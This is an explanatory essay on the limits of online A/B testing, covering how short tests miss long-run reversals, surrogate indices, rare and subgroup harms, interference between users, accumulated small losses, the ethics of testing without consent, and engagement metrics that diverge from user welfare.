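A company that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision in 905 of the 1,000 cases. The two-week rule agreed more often, but it missed about a third of the changes that the two-month decision favored launching.

Its mistakes were fairly harmless, however, because it never favored a version that had a significant negative effect at two months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed winners by running about 53% more tests, while moving from two-month to two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. Short tests are therefore probably better for Netflix, provided the extra ideas take little effort to develop and are as good as the others.

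The two-week prediction also had an advantage because the two-month outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used to make the prediction. A comparison that ends after two months cannot detect a reversal that takes a year.

### Changes that reverse

Three of the best-known reversals come from Facebook and YouTube:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends some users fewer notifications | Usage falls | After a year, usage is higher than in the control group |
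| Facebook removes quality terms from some users' feed ranking | After one month, users see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, users are less active |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the holdout |

The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's own account of the notification test. Facebook's analysts sent only the few notifications they expected users to rate most highly. They suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year.

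Cunningham and colleagues describe the other two cases. The quality terms were parts of Facebook's ranking formula that pushed down low-quality posts, and the most important ones targeted clickbait and "ad farms". If Facebook had judged the removal after one month, it could have counted the extra activity as a success and dropped its defenses against clickbait. The evidence for the later decline is weaker than the evidence for the early gain. It comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the size of the decline.

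Changes that affect content quality are prone to reversals because people click on a headline before they know whether the article is good. The click is recorded immediately, but disappointment builds up over many visits. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. Facebook users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the most widely seen. A change that favors engaging posts will often lower quality, but a short test will mostly measure the engagement.

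The risk behind Bing's choice of criterion also appeared when the company tested deliberately worse search results on some users. These users rephrased their queries more at first, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Similarly, a game that pushes its players harder to spend money earns more this month but loses revenue later if they quit. A short pricing test can mislead because it ends before all the sales are made. Suppose an Airbnb host raises the price of an August night. Fewer guests book it in March, so a March test shows a loss, but the night may still sell for more in June. Airbnb has found that short-run and long-run effects can have opposite signs because guests differ in how far ahead they book.

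In the cases where users gradually change their behavior, a simple formula describes what happens:

effect after *t* months = immediate effect + learned effect × (1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>)

Here *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the learned effect to appear. Suppose a game's new offers raise revenue by 5% at once but gradually drive away players who would have brought in 8% of revenue. With a half-life of one month, the net effect would be +2.7% after half a month, +1% after one month, −1% after two months and −3% in the end. A two-week test would correctly measure the early gain but lead the company to keep offers that eventually reduce revenue.

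Workshop participants gave a half-life of around one month for the effect of ranking changes on daily active users. If such an effect starts at zero and approaches its full size with that half-life, a seven-day test will show only about 15% of it.

### Advertising at Google and Pandora

Google's researchers studied what they call ads blindness, in which people learn to look at or click on ads less often. According to a blog post about their work, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a company that wants to show more ads has to include worse ones. Revenue rises at first, but people then pay less attention to ads and some stop coming back.

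Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running a long test was not enough to measure the learned effect of changing the ads, because the immediate effect is often much larger and shifts with the seasons and with other updates. They found two ways to separate the two effects.

One method was to show both groups the same ads after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned during the previous months, but researchers had to wait until the end for a result. The other method was to pick a new random set of users each day, show them the changed ads for that day only, and compare them with users who had seen the changed ads all along. Both sets saw the same ads that day, so a difference in clicks reflected past exposure, and the researchers could watch it develop.

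In ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly the kind of curve described above. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues write that this benefited both users and the business.

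At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effect of advertising took even longer to develop. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups had different ad schedules, from three single ads an hour to six pairs. Because advertisers did not fill every slot and the schedules applied only in the mobile app, the group with the most ads heard only 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

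By the final month, the group with the most ads was listening 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest was listening 1.8% more. These gaps widened for a year and mostly leveled off only after 12 to 15 months. Early in the experiment, 1% more ads appeared to reduce listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the estimate was 0.07%. About 40% of the decline in the final month came from people who did not listen at all that month.

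In a later 18-month experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening also took more than a year to settle. Paid subscriptions settled in less than six months, so two outcomes of the same change can need tests of different lengths.

At Pandora, more ads reduced listening throughout the experiment, but the effect estimated after the first month was less than a third of the final estimate. By the final estimate, 10% more ads an hour would reduce listening by 0.7%, so people would still hear about 9% more ads in total. The larger estimate would therefore not necessarily have changed a decision about how many ads to run.

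### Predicting the long run from the short run

Few companies will wait 15 months for a result, so they use surrogates, which are short-run measurements that stand in for the long-run effect. The simplest, called an autosurrogate, is the short-run effect on the metric the company ultimately cares about, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, if early gains in daily users have usually shrunk by half, the company can halve the next early gain to predict the long-run one. Netflix's prediction used a slightly more elaborate version, with a separate weight for each of the first 14 days.

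An autosurrogate is a short-term measure of the same outcome that an experiment aims to predict in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate with more complex methods. Autosurrogates work poorly when the outcome is rare, as with travel bookings, or when a short test has no equivalent measure, as when a one-week test is used to predict how many people use a product each month. They are also difficult to use for entirely new products.

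For such cases, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several short-run measures into a surrogate index. Suppose the online shop has run its two-week test of "Continue" and wants to know the effect on spending over a year. It would proceed as follows:

1. Use past customers' records to find out how two weeks of behavior predict a year's spending. Suppose the best formula is $50 + $30 × orders + $4 × visits.
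2. Apply the formula to every customer in the test.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

If "Continue" adds 0.02 orders per customer but reduces visits by 0.05, the estimated effect is a gain of $0.40 per customer ($30 × 0.02 − $4 × 0.05).

Short experiments can predict long-run effects well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index of short-term outcomes against 18 months of observed revenue. From the first month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue.

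### What has to be true

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the short test assigned customers to versions at random, which a company can ensure. The second, surrogacy, is that the version a customer saw does not help predict the long-run outcome once the company knows that customer's short-run outcomes and earlier characteristics. The third, comparability, is that the link between short-run and long-run outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new test.

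Surrogacy requires the whole long-run effect to pass through the measured short-run outcomes. Suppose some customers press "Continue" by accident, receive a parcel they didn't want, and shop elsewhere the following autumn. Their two weeks of orders and visits would look normal or better, so the index would miss the loss.

The assumption can fail even when the short-run measures capture everything the change does. Loyal customers order more in any two weeks and also spend more over the year, so part of the $30 in the formula reflects their loyalty rather than the effect of an extra order. If an order caused by the new label adds only $5 to the year's spending, the true effect is $5 × 0.02 − $4 × 0.05, a loss of $0.10 per customer, even though the index predicted a gain. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox, and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and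 Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how this kind of hidden difference between users could make engagement rise while retention falls.

Adding more short-run measures makes surrogacy more plausible, but managers find a complicated index hard to trust when nobody can explain why it moved. The estimate can also look more certain than it is, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in later behavior. Its confidence intervals are therefore often narrow, and they don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

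Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate. The shop's label would keep affecting customers every time they visited, and two weeks of data cannot show the effect of seeing it in month six. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found clear violations of both surrogacy and comparability in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They instead propose a method that takes the daily effects from the first 20 days of a new test, finds the past tests that began most similarly, and uses those to predict the effect on day 55. The method still depends on having past tests that resemble the new one.

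Pandora's data support learning from experiments. Goli and colleagues estimated the effects of ads from ordinary records, without using the random assignment. Several standard methods suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

### When teams aim at the surrogate

A surrogate can also stop working because a company uses it. One workshop participant described a team whose past tests link higher engagement on day 7 to higher engagement on day 60. In those tests, people probably came back on day 7 because they liked the product. If the team now sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise even if people don't like the product any more than before, so it will no longer predict day-60 engagement.

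For this reason, participants thought a surrogate generally works only for the kind of change whose tests it was derived from. A surrogate based on notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking test, and even for notifications it can go out of date as teams change what they send.

Chance differences between test groups can distort the formula when it is learned from experiments. Suppose a new version does nothing, but its group happens to contain more heavy users. Engagement will look better on both day 7 and day 60. Across hundreds of such tests, the two measures will appear closely linked even though none of the changes had any effect. One remedy, as with the winner's curse, is to split each test's users at random. Here, analysts measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

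### Few long tests, and unusual ones

The belief that reversals are rare rests mostly on professional experience. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, mainly because long tests are expensive. Estimating a ten-component index from experiments alone requires at least ten long experiments, and many companies have too few relevant ones.

Long tests are unrepresentative of experiments in general. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to end obvious failures. They reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Companies therefore have more evidence on whether early gains last than on whether early losses do. A test of a change like Facebook's reduced notifications, which looked bad at first, would often end before anyone could see the results recover.

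Short tests also miss most infrequent customers. A two-week test at the shop would include nearly all of its weekly customers but few of those who buy twice a year, and the new label might affect the two groups differently.

Later measurements can leave out users who have quit. In a paper on estimating users' lifetime value from short tests, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a streaming service that adds ads between streams. Clicks per active user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, so the long-run effect looked neutral. But more users left, and total clicks over users' remaining time on the service fell. If 1,000 people make two clicks each and 100 of them quit, the average among the rest can stay at two while the total drops from 2,000 to 1,800.

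### Holdouts

The most direct remedy is to keep a holdout for months or years. Participants agreed that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable, because a company can use them to check whether its surrogates have predicted correctly. Since reversals are more common with content quality, heavy monetization and pricing, a company that can run only a few holdouts should probably start with those areas.

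Besides taking a long time, a holdout requires engineers to keep the old version working, and if the change is good, the holdout group goes without it. The result can also be hard to interpret. Teams often keep improving a feature while the test runs, or add other changes to the test, so the final difference reflects the combined effect of all the changes. That is useful for judging a year's work, including small losses that no single test detected, but teams can't tell from it which change caused those losses.

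Even a perfect holdout measures only the outcomes the company chose. Pandora's heavier ad schedules led more listeners to buy its ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. A test of long-run revenue would count those payments as a benefit, although some of these people paid because Pandora had made the free service worse for them. Effects on users' own interests are harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often people say they experience harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

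## Which harms can a well-run experiment fail to show?

A company can randomize its users correctly, choose its metrics in advance, run a test long enough to catch delayed effects, and still miss serious harm. The harm may be too rare to detect, or it may fall on a small group and be hidden by the average. It may also affect the control group, or come from many changes whose individual effects are too small to measure. Sometimes a test does measure a harm, but only after people have suffered it. If a company wrongs people by testing on them without their knowledge, comparing the groups will not show it.

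### Rare and severe harm

Suppose a navigation app with 800 million users is considering a new map display that drivers look at for slightly longer. Crashes normally injure 10 in every million users over the length of a test, and the new display raises this to 12. If everyone had the display, crashes would injure 1,600 more people (800 million × 2 per million) over the same length of time.

The rule of thumb for sample size shows how hard this is to detect. For an event this rare, the variance is almost the same as the rate itself, which averages 11 per million across the two groups:

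*n* = 16 × 0.000011 ÷ 0.000002² = 44 million users per group

With 500,000 users per group, the company should expect about five injuries in the control group and six in the treatment group. Chance often produces a gap of that size, so the team would correctly report no significant difference in injuries, but this result would be almost no evidence that the display is safe.

Even if no one in a treatment group of *n* users were injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For 500,000 users, that is six per million, or 4,800 injuries among 800 million people. Running the test for twice as long would roughly double the injuries in each group, but the company would still need 22 million users per group.

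These figures assume that the company hears about every injury, but drivers rarely report a crash to the maker of their map. If the company learned of only one injury in ten, it would need 440 million users per group, and the two groups together would be larger than the app's whole user base. A change can also reduce the number of reports without preventing any problems. If a redesign made the "Report a problem" link harder to find, users would file fewer reports, and a test that counted reports would show an improvement.

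The most practical remedy is to measure a more common event that often comes before the injury. Suppose the phones' motion sensors show that 1% of users brake very hard during the test, and the new display raises this to 1.2%. The company could detect this increase, also of a fifth, with about 44,000 users per group, a thousandth as many. The measure could still mislead, as any surrogate can. If some drivers look at the map and never brake at all, crashes could rise more than hard braking does.

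The company therefore also needs to investigate individual crashes. One well-documented case in which the driver was looking at the new display would be more informative than a comparison of six injuries with five.

### Harm to a small group

In the online shop's test, "Continue" raised the order rate from 5% to 5.15%. This average could hide a large loss. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers are blind or partially sighted and use a screen reader (a program that reads web pages aloud), and a coding mistake stops it from reading the new button properly.

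| Customers | Share of customers | Order rate with "Buy now" | Order rate with "Continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 5% | 5.2% |
| All customers | 100% | 5% | 5.15% |

Each group of 500,000 would include about 10,000 screen-reader users, and their orders would fall from 500 to 250. That difference is more than nine standard errors, so an analysis of those users alone would clearly show it. But websites generally can't tell who uses a screen reader, so the shop would have to ask its customers or recruit screen-reader users for a separate test.

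A milder harm would be difficult to detect even with the right data. If the share of screen-reader users who order fell by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, the shop would need about 30,400 screen-reader users in each group. Because they make up 2% of customers, each group would need about 1.5 million customers. In general, detecting an effect in 2% of customers takes 50 times as many customers as detecting an effect of the same size in all of them.

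Checking every possible group produces false alarms, just as checking many metrics does. If the shop divided its customers into 50 separate groups by age, country and device, and the new label harmed none of them, the shop would still have about a 72% chance of finding a statistically significant loss in at least one group. A stricter significance threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the shop would then need even more users in each group to detect a real loss, and the groups are already small.

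A better approach is to name in advance a few groups that could plausibly suffer serious harm, such as children or people who have asked a gambling site to limit their spending, and to set a guardrail for each. If another group unexpectedly does badly, the company can repeat the test on new users from that group before deciding whether the harm is real.

A company can measure the effect on people at risk only if it can identify them. A game's developer may not know which players have a gambling problem, and a social network may not know who is depressed. Each user also sees only one version, so nobody can observe how that person would have fared with the other. If a change helps half of its users and harms the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero, and it is also zero in any subgroup with equal numbers of both.

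Comparing extremes can reveal some of this hidden harm. For example, the game's developer could compare how many players in each group spend over $1,000 a month, as well as the groups' average spending. An increase in the number of these players would be a warning even if the average stayed the same.

### Effects on other people

The standard analysis of an A/B test assumes that each user's behavior depends only on the version that user gets. When one user's version affects another user's outcome, statisticians call it interference. It is common wherever users talk to each other, compete or trade.

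Interference between the groups in an experiment can hide a harm. Suppose a social app gives half its users a tool for messaging strangers. Users without the tool send an average of one hostile message a month, and users with it send 1.4. Both groups send messages to people in both groups, so users in each group receive an average of 1.2 hostile messages. The test finds no difference in messages received, and a larger test would confirm that result more precisely. Once everyone has the tool, users receive an average of 1.4 hostile messages, 40% more than before the test. The company could have detected the harm by counting the hostile messages each group sent.

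In a marketplace, interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a rental site charges higher fees on half its listings, and the owners of those listings raise their prices by 10%. Each half would normally get 100 bookings. The higher prices drive ten guests away from the more expensive half. Eight leave the site, and two book a listing in the cheaper half, so the experiment shows a gap of 12 bookings (90 against 102). If every listing had the higher price, those two guests would have nothing cheaper to switch to. Assuming they would book anyway, the site would lose only 8 bookings per 100.

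| | Higher-fee listings | Comparison | Apparent effect of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings in the test | 90 | 102 (control listings) | 12 fewer |
| Bookings after a full launch | 92 | 100 (before the launch) | 8 fewer |
| Owners' takings in the test | 99 | 102 (control listings) | a loss |
| Owners' takings after a full launch | 101.2 | 100 (before the launch) | a small gain |

Takings are bookings multiplied by price, before fees, with the old price set at 1. The test overstates the loss of bookings by half and gets the direction of the effect on takings wrong, even though the site randomized its listings correctly and measured everything accurately.

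Airbnb measured this problem in a real test of higher fees for hosts, described by Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They sorted similar listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher fee listing by listing, as in an ordinary test. In the rest, all listings in a cluster had the same fee, so a guest comparing similar listings would usually find the same fee on each.

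Under the ordinary method, the fee appeared to reduce bookings by an average of 0.345 per listing during the experiment. Assigning whole clusters of listings lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.28. The true bias was probably larger, because listings in different clusters still compete somewhat. Two earlier studies cited by Holtz and colleagues found that ordinary marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100%.

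The bias probably came from guests choosing between listings rather than from hosts copying one another. Over a month, only 13.3% of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and only 21.3% viewed a listing page there.

Assigning whole clusters instead of individual listings makes a test less precise, because listings in the same cluster tend to do well or badly together. If each cluster contains *m* listings and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the test needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many listings for the same precision. With 100 listings per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, it needs about six times as many. Using clusters to reveal a shared harm therefore makes rare harms harder to detect.

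Other designs have different drawbacks. A switchback test turns the change on and off for the whole market at random times. This suits markets that match buyers and sellers quickly, but Airbnb guests may compare listings for weeks and see both versions before they book. Another design randomizes both buyers and sellers, and applies the change only when the buyer and the seller are both in the treatment group. This is impossible for changes that affect only one side, such as a tool that helps sellers set prices. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) reports that platforms still often randomize only customers or only listings, despite the bias, because doing so is easier and gives less noisy results.

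Some effects on others begin only after a full launch. If a news app shows 5% of its readers a feed that favors angry headlines, publishers have little reason to write more of them until the app gives that feed to all readers. Testing the feed on everyone in a few regions could reveal this response from local newspapers, but probably not from national ones.

The people affected may not be users. A rental site's experiment covers guests and hosts, but it doesn't measure how well the neighbors sleep. To find out, the site would have to randomize by neighborhood or city and compare something like the number of noise complaints made to local authorities.

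### Small losses that add up

Suppose the shop launches 100 changes in a year. Each adds something the managers want, such as a banner or a pop-up, and each reduces orders by 0.05%. Together they reduce orders by nearly 5%, since 0.9995<sup>100</sup> is about 0.951.

The shop could not detect any of these losses on its own. With an order rate of 5%, a loss of 0.05% is 0.0025 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 1.2 billion users per group. Launching 100 changes is not unusual for a large company. Bing eventually released the code from 33.4% of 21,220 experiments to all users, according to a research summary from Microsoft's Experimentation Platform, the team that built Microsoft's A/B testing system. At that rate, a company would reach 100 launches after about 300 experiments.

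Running a test longer might not make harms much easier to detect. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) points out that the variance of some metrics stops falling after perhaps two weeks. For instance, pages always load slowly for people with slow internet connections, and another month of data doesn't remove that difference between users.

Adding up the results of all 100 tests wouldn't reveal the loss either. With 500,000 users per group, each estimate has a standard error of 0.044 percentage points. The sum of the 100 estimates has a standard error of about 0.44 points, which is larger than the total loss of 0.24 points.

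A holdout group that receives none of the 100 changes works much better. The combined loss is almost 100 times as large as the loss from a single change, so detecting it takes roughly a ten-thousandth as many users, about 128,000 per group. This is the best remedy for accumulated harm, though it doesn't show which of the banners and pop-ups to remove.

A guardrail that applies to each change separately cannot limit their total effect. The shop's managers said they would tolerate a rise of up to 0.05 percentage points in the share of customers who contact support. Twenty changes that each added 0.04 points would all be acceptable, but together they would raise the share from 1% to 1.8%. The managers could instead set a limit for the whole year and use the holdout to check whether the shop stayed within it.

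### Harm that comes before the result

An experiment can detect a harm only by letting some people experience it. This hardly matters if the harm is a slow page, but it does if the harm is an injury or the publication of someone's private photos. Turning off the feature flag then prevents further cases but does not undo the harm to people already affected.

We can calculate the minimum number of people who must be hurt before a comparison can detect the harm. Suppose only the change causes a particular injury, and the two groups are the same size. If the change were harmless, each injury would be equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance of all *k* injuries occurring in the same group would be 2 × 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 6% for five injuries and 3% for six. A team that waits for a result below the usual 5% threshold must therefore wait until at least six people are hurt, even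 in this unusually clear case.

A staged rollout reduces the number of people a bad change harms. If a change seriously harms one user in 10,000, launching it to ten million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them, while a first stage of 1% would harm about ten. Microsoft's Experimentation Platform combines staged rollouts with experiments in a method called controlled rollout, which compares people with and without the change at every stage of a release. The team sets how long each stage lasts and what result the change needs to continue. Microsoft researchers examined hundreds of these rollouts in Office.

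Bing's records suggest that early tests catch many problems. Testing a change took an average of 42 days, usually with several runs of a week or two. Researchers who studied these records write that a repeat run typically means the team found something that could have hurt users or the business. The tests protected most users from these problems, but the people in the earlier runs had already encountered them.

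If a harm is irreversible, the company should act on the first credible case without waiting for statistical significance. Before the live test, it can also try the change on simulated data or on volunteers who know the risks. Sometimes it can postpone the irreversible step. For example, a feature that makes photos public could first show each user which photos it would publish, without publishing any.

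### Testing people without their knowledge

Nearly everyone who uses a large website takes part in its experiments, mostly without knowing it. If this wrongs people, it wrongs the treatment and control groups equally, so comparing the two groups can't reveal the harm.

The best-known controversy is over a test that Facebook ran on 689,003 people from January 11 to 18, 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook was testing whether seeing friends' emotions changes the emotions people express. For some users it hid a share of the posts that contained positive words, and for others a share of those with negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.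 Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Negative | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

The largest of these effects is about one word in a thousand. The three researchers argued that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. They concluded that friends' posts influence people's moods. But they counted words instead of asking users how they felt, so some may only have been matching the tone of their feed. The results are also averages, which can't show whether the test had a much stronger effect on a few people who were already depressed.

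The public outcry was mostly about how Facebook had run the test, not about the size of the effect. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of an online textbook on social research, identifies two main complaints: users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms, and the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Two of them had worked on the study at Cornell University, but the university's ethics board decided that the project did not fall under its authority because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

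Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out.

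One defense of such tests is that companies constantly change their products without asking anyone, and few people complain. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, call the objection to experiments puzzling for this reason. Their example is Pearson, an education company whose math and computer science software gave students no encouragement. Pearson randomly assigned some schools to versions with encouraging messages, and the press criticized it for experimenting on students. The students without encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had added the messages for everyone without a test, it would probably have avoided the criticism and made its software worse.

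To see whether this reaction is general, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints the checklist on doctors' badges, and others that the director puts it on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted much like the general public.

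In the four experiments where the researchers sorted people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

*Critical condition*, by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, reaches the opposite conclusion, that people object to what a company does to people, not to the fact that it runs a test. In six studies, people found a company's experiment acceptable whenever they found every version in it acceptable, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they disliked one version, they disliked the experiment too, but less than the version itself.

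In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), the same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, also found a statistical problem in the opposing evidence. They imagine an experiment that randomly gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% of people, but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

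The figures Meyer and colleagues published for seven of their scenarios fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of participants who rated each decision inappropriate. The fourth column adds the second and third, which gives the highest possible share of participants who object to at least one policy.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A + B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
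| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

The experiment drew more objections than the sum of objections to the two policies in only one scenario, by 0.3 points. But some people probably object to both policies, so the share who object to at least one is lower than the sum. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this overlap by asking 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario. After adjusting for it, they found that experiments scored 3.48 on average and people's less-preferred policies 3.44, which is no sign that people dislike experiments. Meyer's team disputed that the original analysis needed correcting.

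The adjustment did not cover the hospital scenario or one about a doctor who randomly assigns blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to other things in those two scenarios. A director who could use both badges and posters but withholds one from some patients may seem to be risking lives for no reason, and the doctor may seem to be running a medical trial without permission.

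The direct way to settle the dispute is to have the same people rate both policies and the experiment, as Heck, Chabris and colleagues did in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). They report that some people object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. All four researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper. *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an account by the Danish business school Aarhus BSS of its own staff's later work, disputes that such an aversion is general. The evidence suggests that some people dislike experiments as such, at least in medicine, but that including a bad version in the test angers people more reliably.

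The two research groups disagree about tests of acceptable versions, but companies also test versions they would never want to launch. Bing deliberately slowed its pages and worsened its search results for some users to measure the damage. The argument that a company could have given either version to everyone without complaint doesn't justify these tests. The Facebook study is similar, because many users would probably have objected if Facebook had announced that it would hide their friends' happy posts.

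Surveys also can't settle whether a company wrongs people by testing on them in secret. People may accept a practice because they know little about it, or object to one that does them no harm. Asking for consent to every change of button color would be impractical, and people would soon stop reading the requests. But a company could ask for specific consent and get outside review only for tests that deliberately make a product worse or try to influence users' emotions, and let people opt out of the rest. If people opt out before the company assigns the groups, the comparison among the remaining users is still fair, although its results may not apply to those who opted out.

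## Can the metrics improve while users are left worse off?

A change can raise a company's main metric for the same reason that it harms users. If a video app starts the next episode automatically, people will probably watch more, and some of them will regret it later. An A/B test would measure the extra viewing accurately, and the company would count the change as a success.

The general argument is that companies keep the changes that raise engagement or retention, but people return to products they would rather resist as well as to products that serve them well. A map that gets them to work on time brings them back, and so does a game that keeps them up past midnight or a chatbot that flatters them. Usage figures don't distinguish between these cases, so a company that selects changes by usage can end up favoring either kind of product without intending to. It is harder to establish how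 often this leaves users worse off, and most of the evidence comes from social media.

### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absentmindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. The host would also have seen an empty bowl if it had held salad, but then refilling it would have been fine.

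Their model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user views a series of posts. After each one, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. But with probability *p*, a post appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next post automatically, even if system 2 has had enough. The researchers call *p* "moreishness". A post is worth *v* on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards. Viewing it always costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average:

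posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the posts after that. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, and the company tests two changes:

| Version | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
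| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts that are harder to stop viewing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by 40%, so a test that measured session length would show the same gain for both, however many users it included. The company in this model wants to benefit its users but goes wrong by assuming that their behavior reflects what they want.

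Measuring retention gives only limited protection. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects a net benefit. If *p* rises above about 0.83, the user quits "cold turkey". The company would then see that it had gone too far, but its figures would keep improving until then. Sessions are longest, at 15 posts, when the user's net benefit has fallen to zero.

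Moreishness isn't always bad, because compelling posts may also be better ones. If *v* equals 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* increases to 0.5, then falls to zero when *p* is about 0.9. Longer sessions can therefore leave users better or worse off, depending on which posts the company is adding.

In the model, past use doesn't change what the user wants later, so it leaves out part of what makes things addictive. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, but someone who plans to read philosophy in the evening and watches football instead may prefer football.

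A company with thousands of ideas also has to consider which ones its tests select. Suppose each idea changes both the minutes a day that users are glad they spent and the minutes they regret, that the two changes are independent, and that the average idea changes neither. Choosing ideas by total minutes favors whichever kind of minutes varies more from idea to idea. If regretted minutes have twice the standard deviation of welcome ones, each extra minute of use brings an average net loss of 0.6 minutes (welcome minutes minus regretted ones). If welcome minutes vary twice as much, each extra minute brings an average net gain of 0.6.

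### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a ranking that increased use also gave people what they said they wanted. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes.

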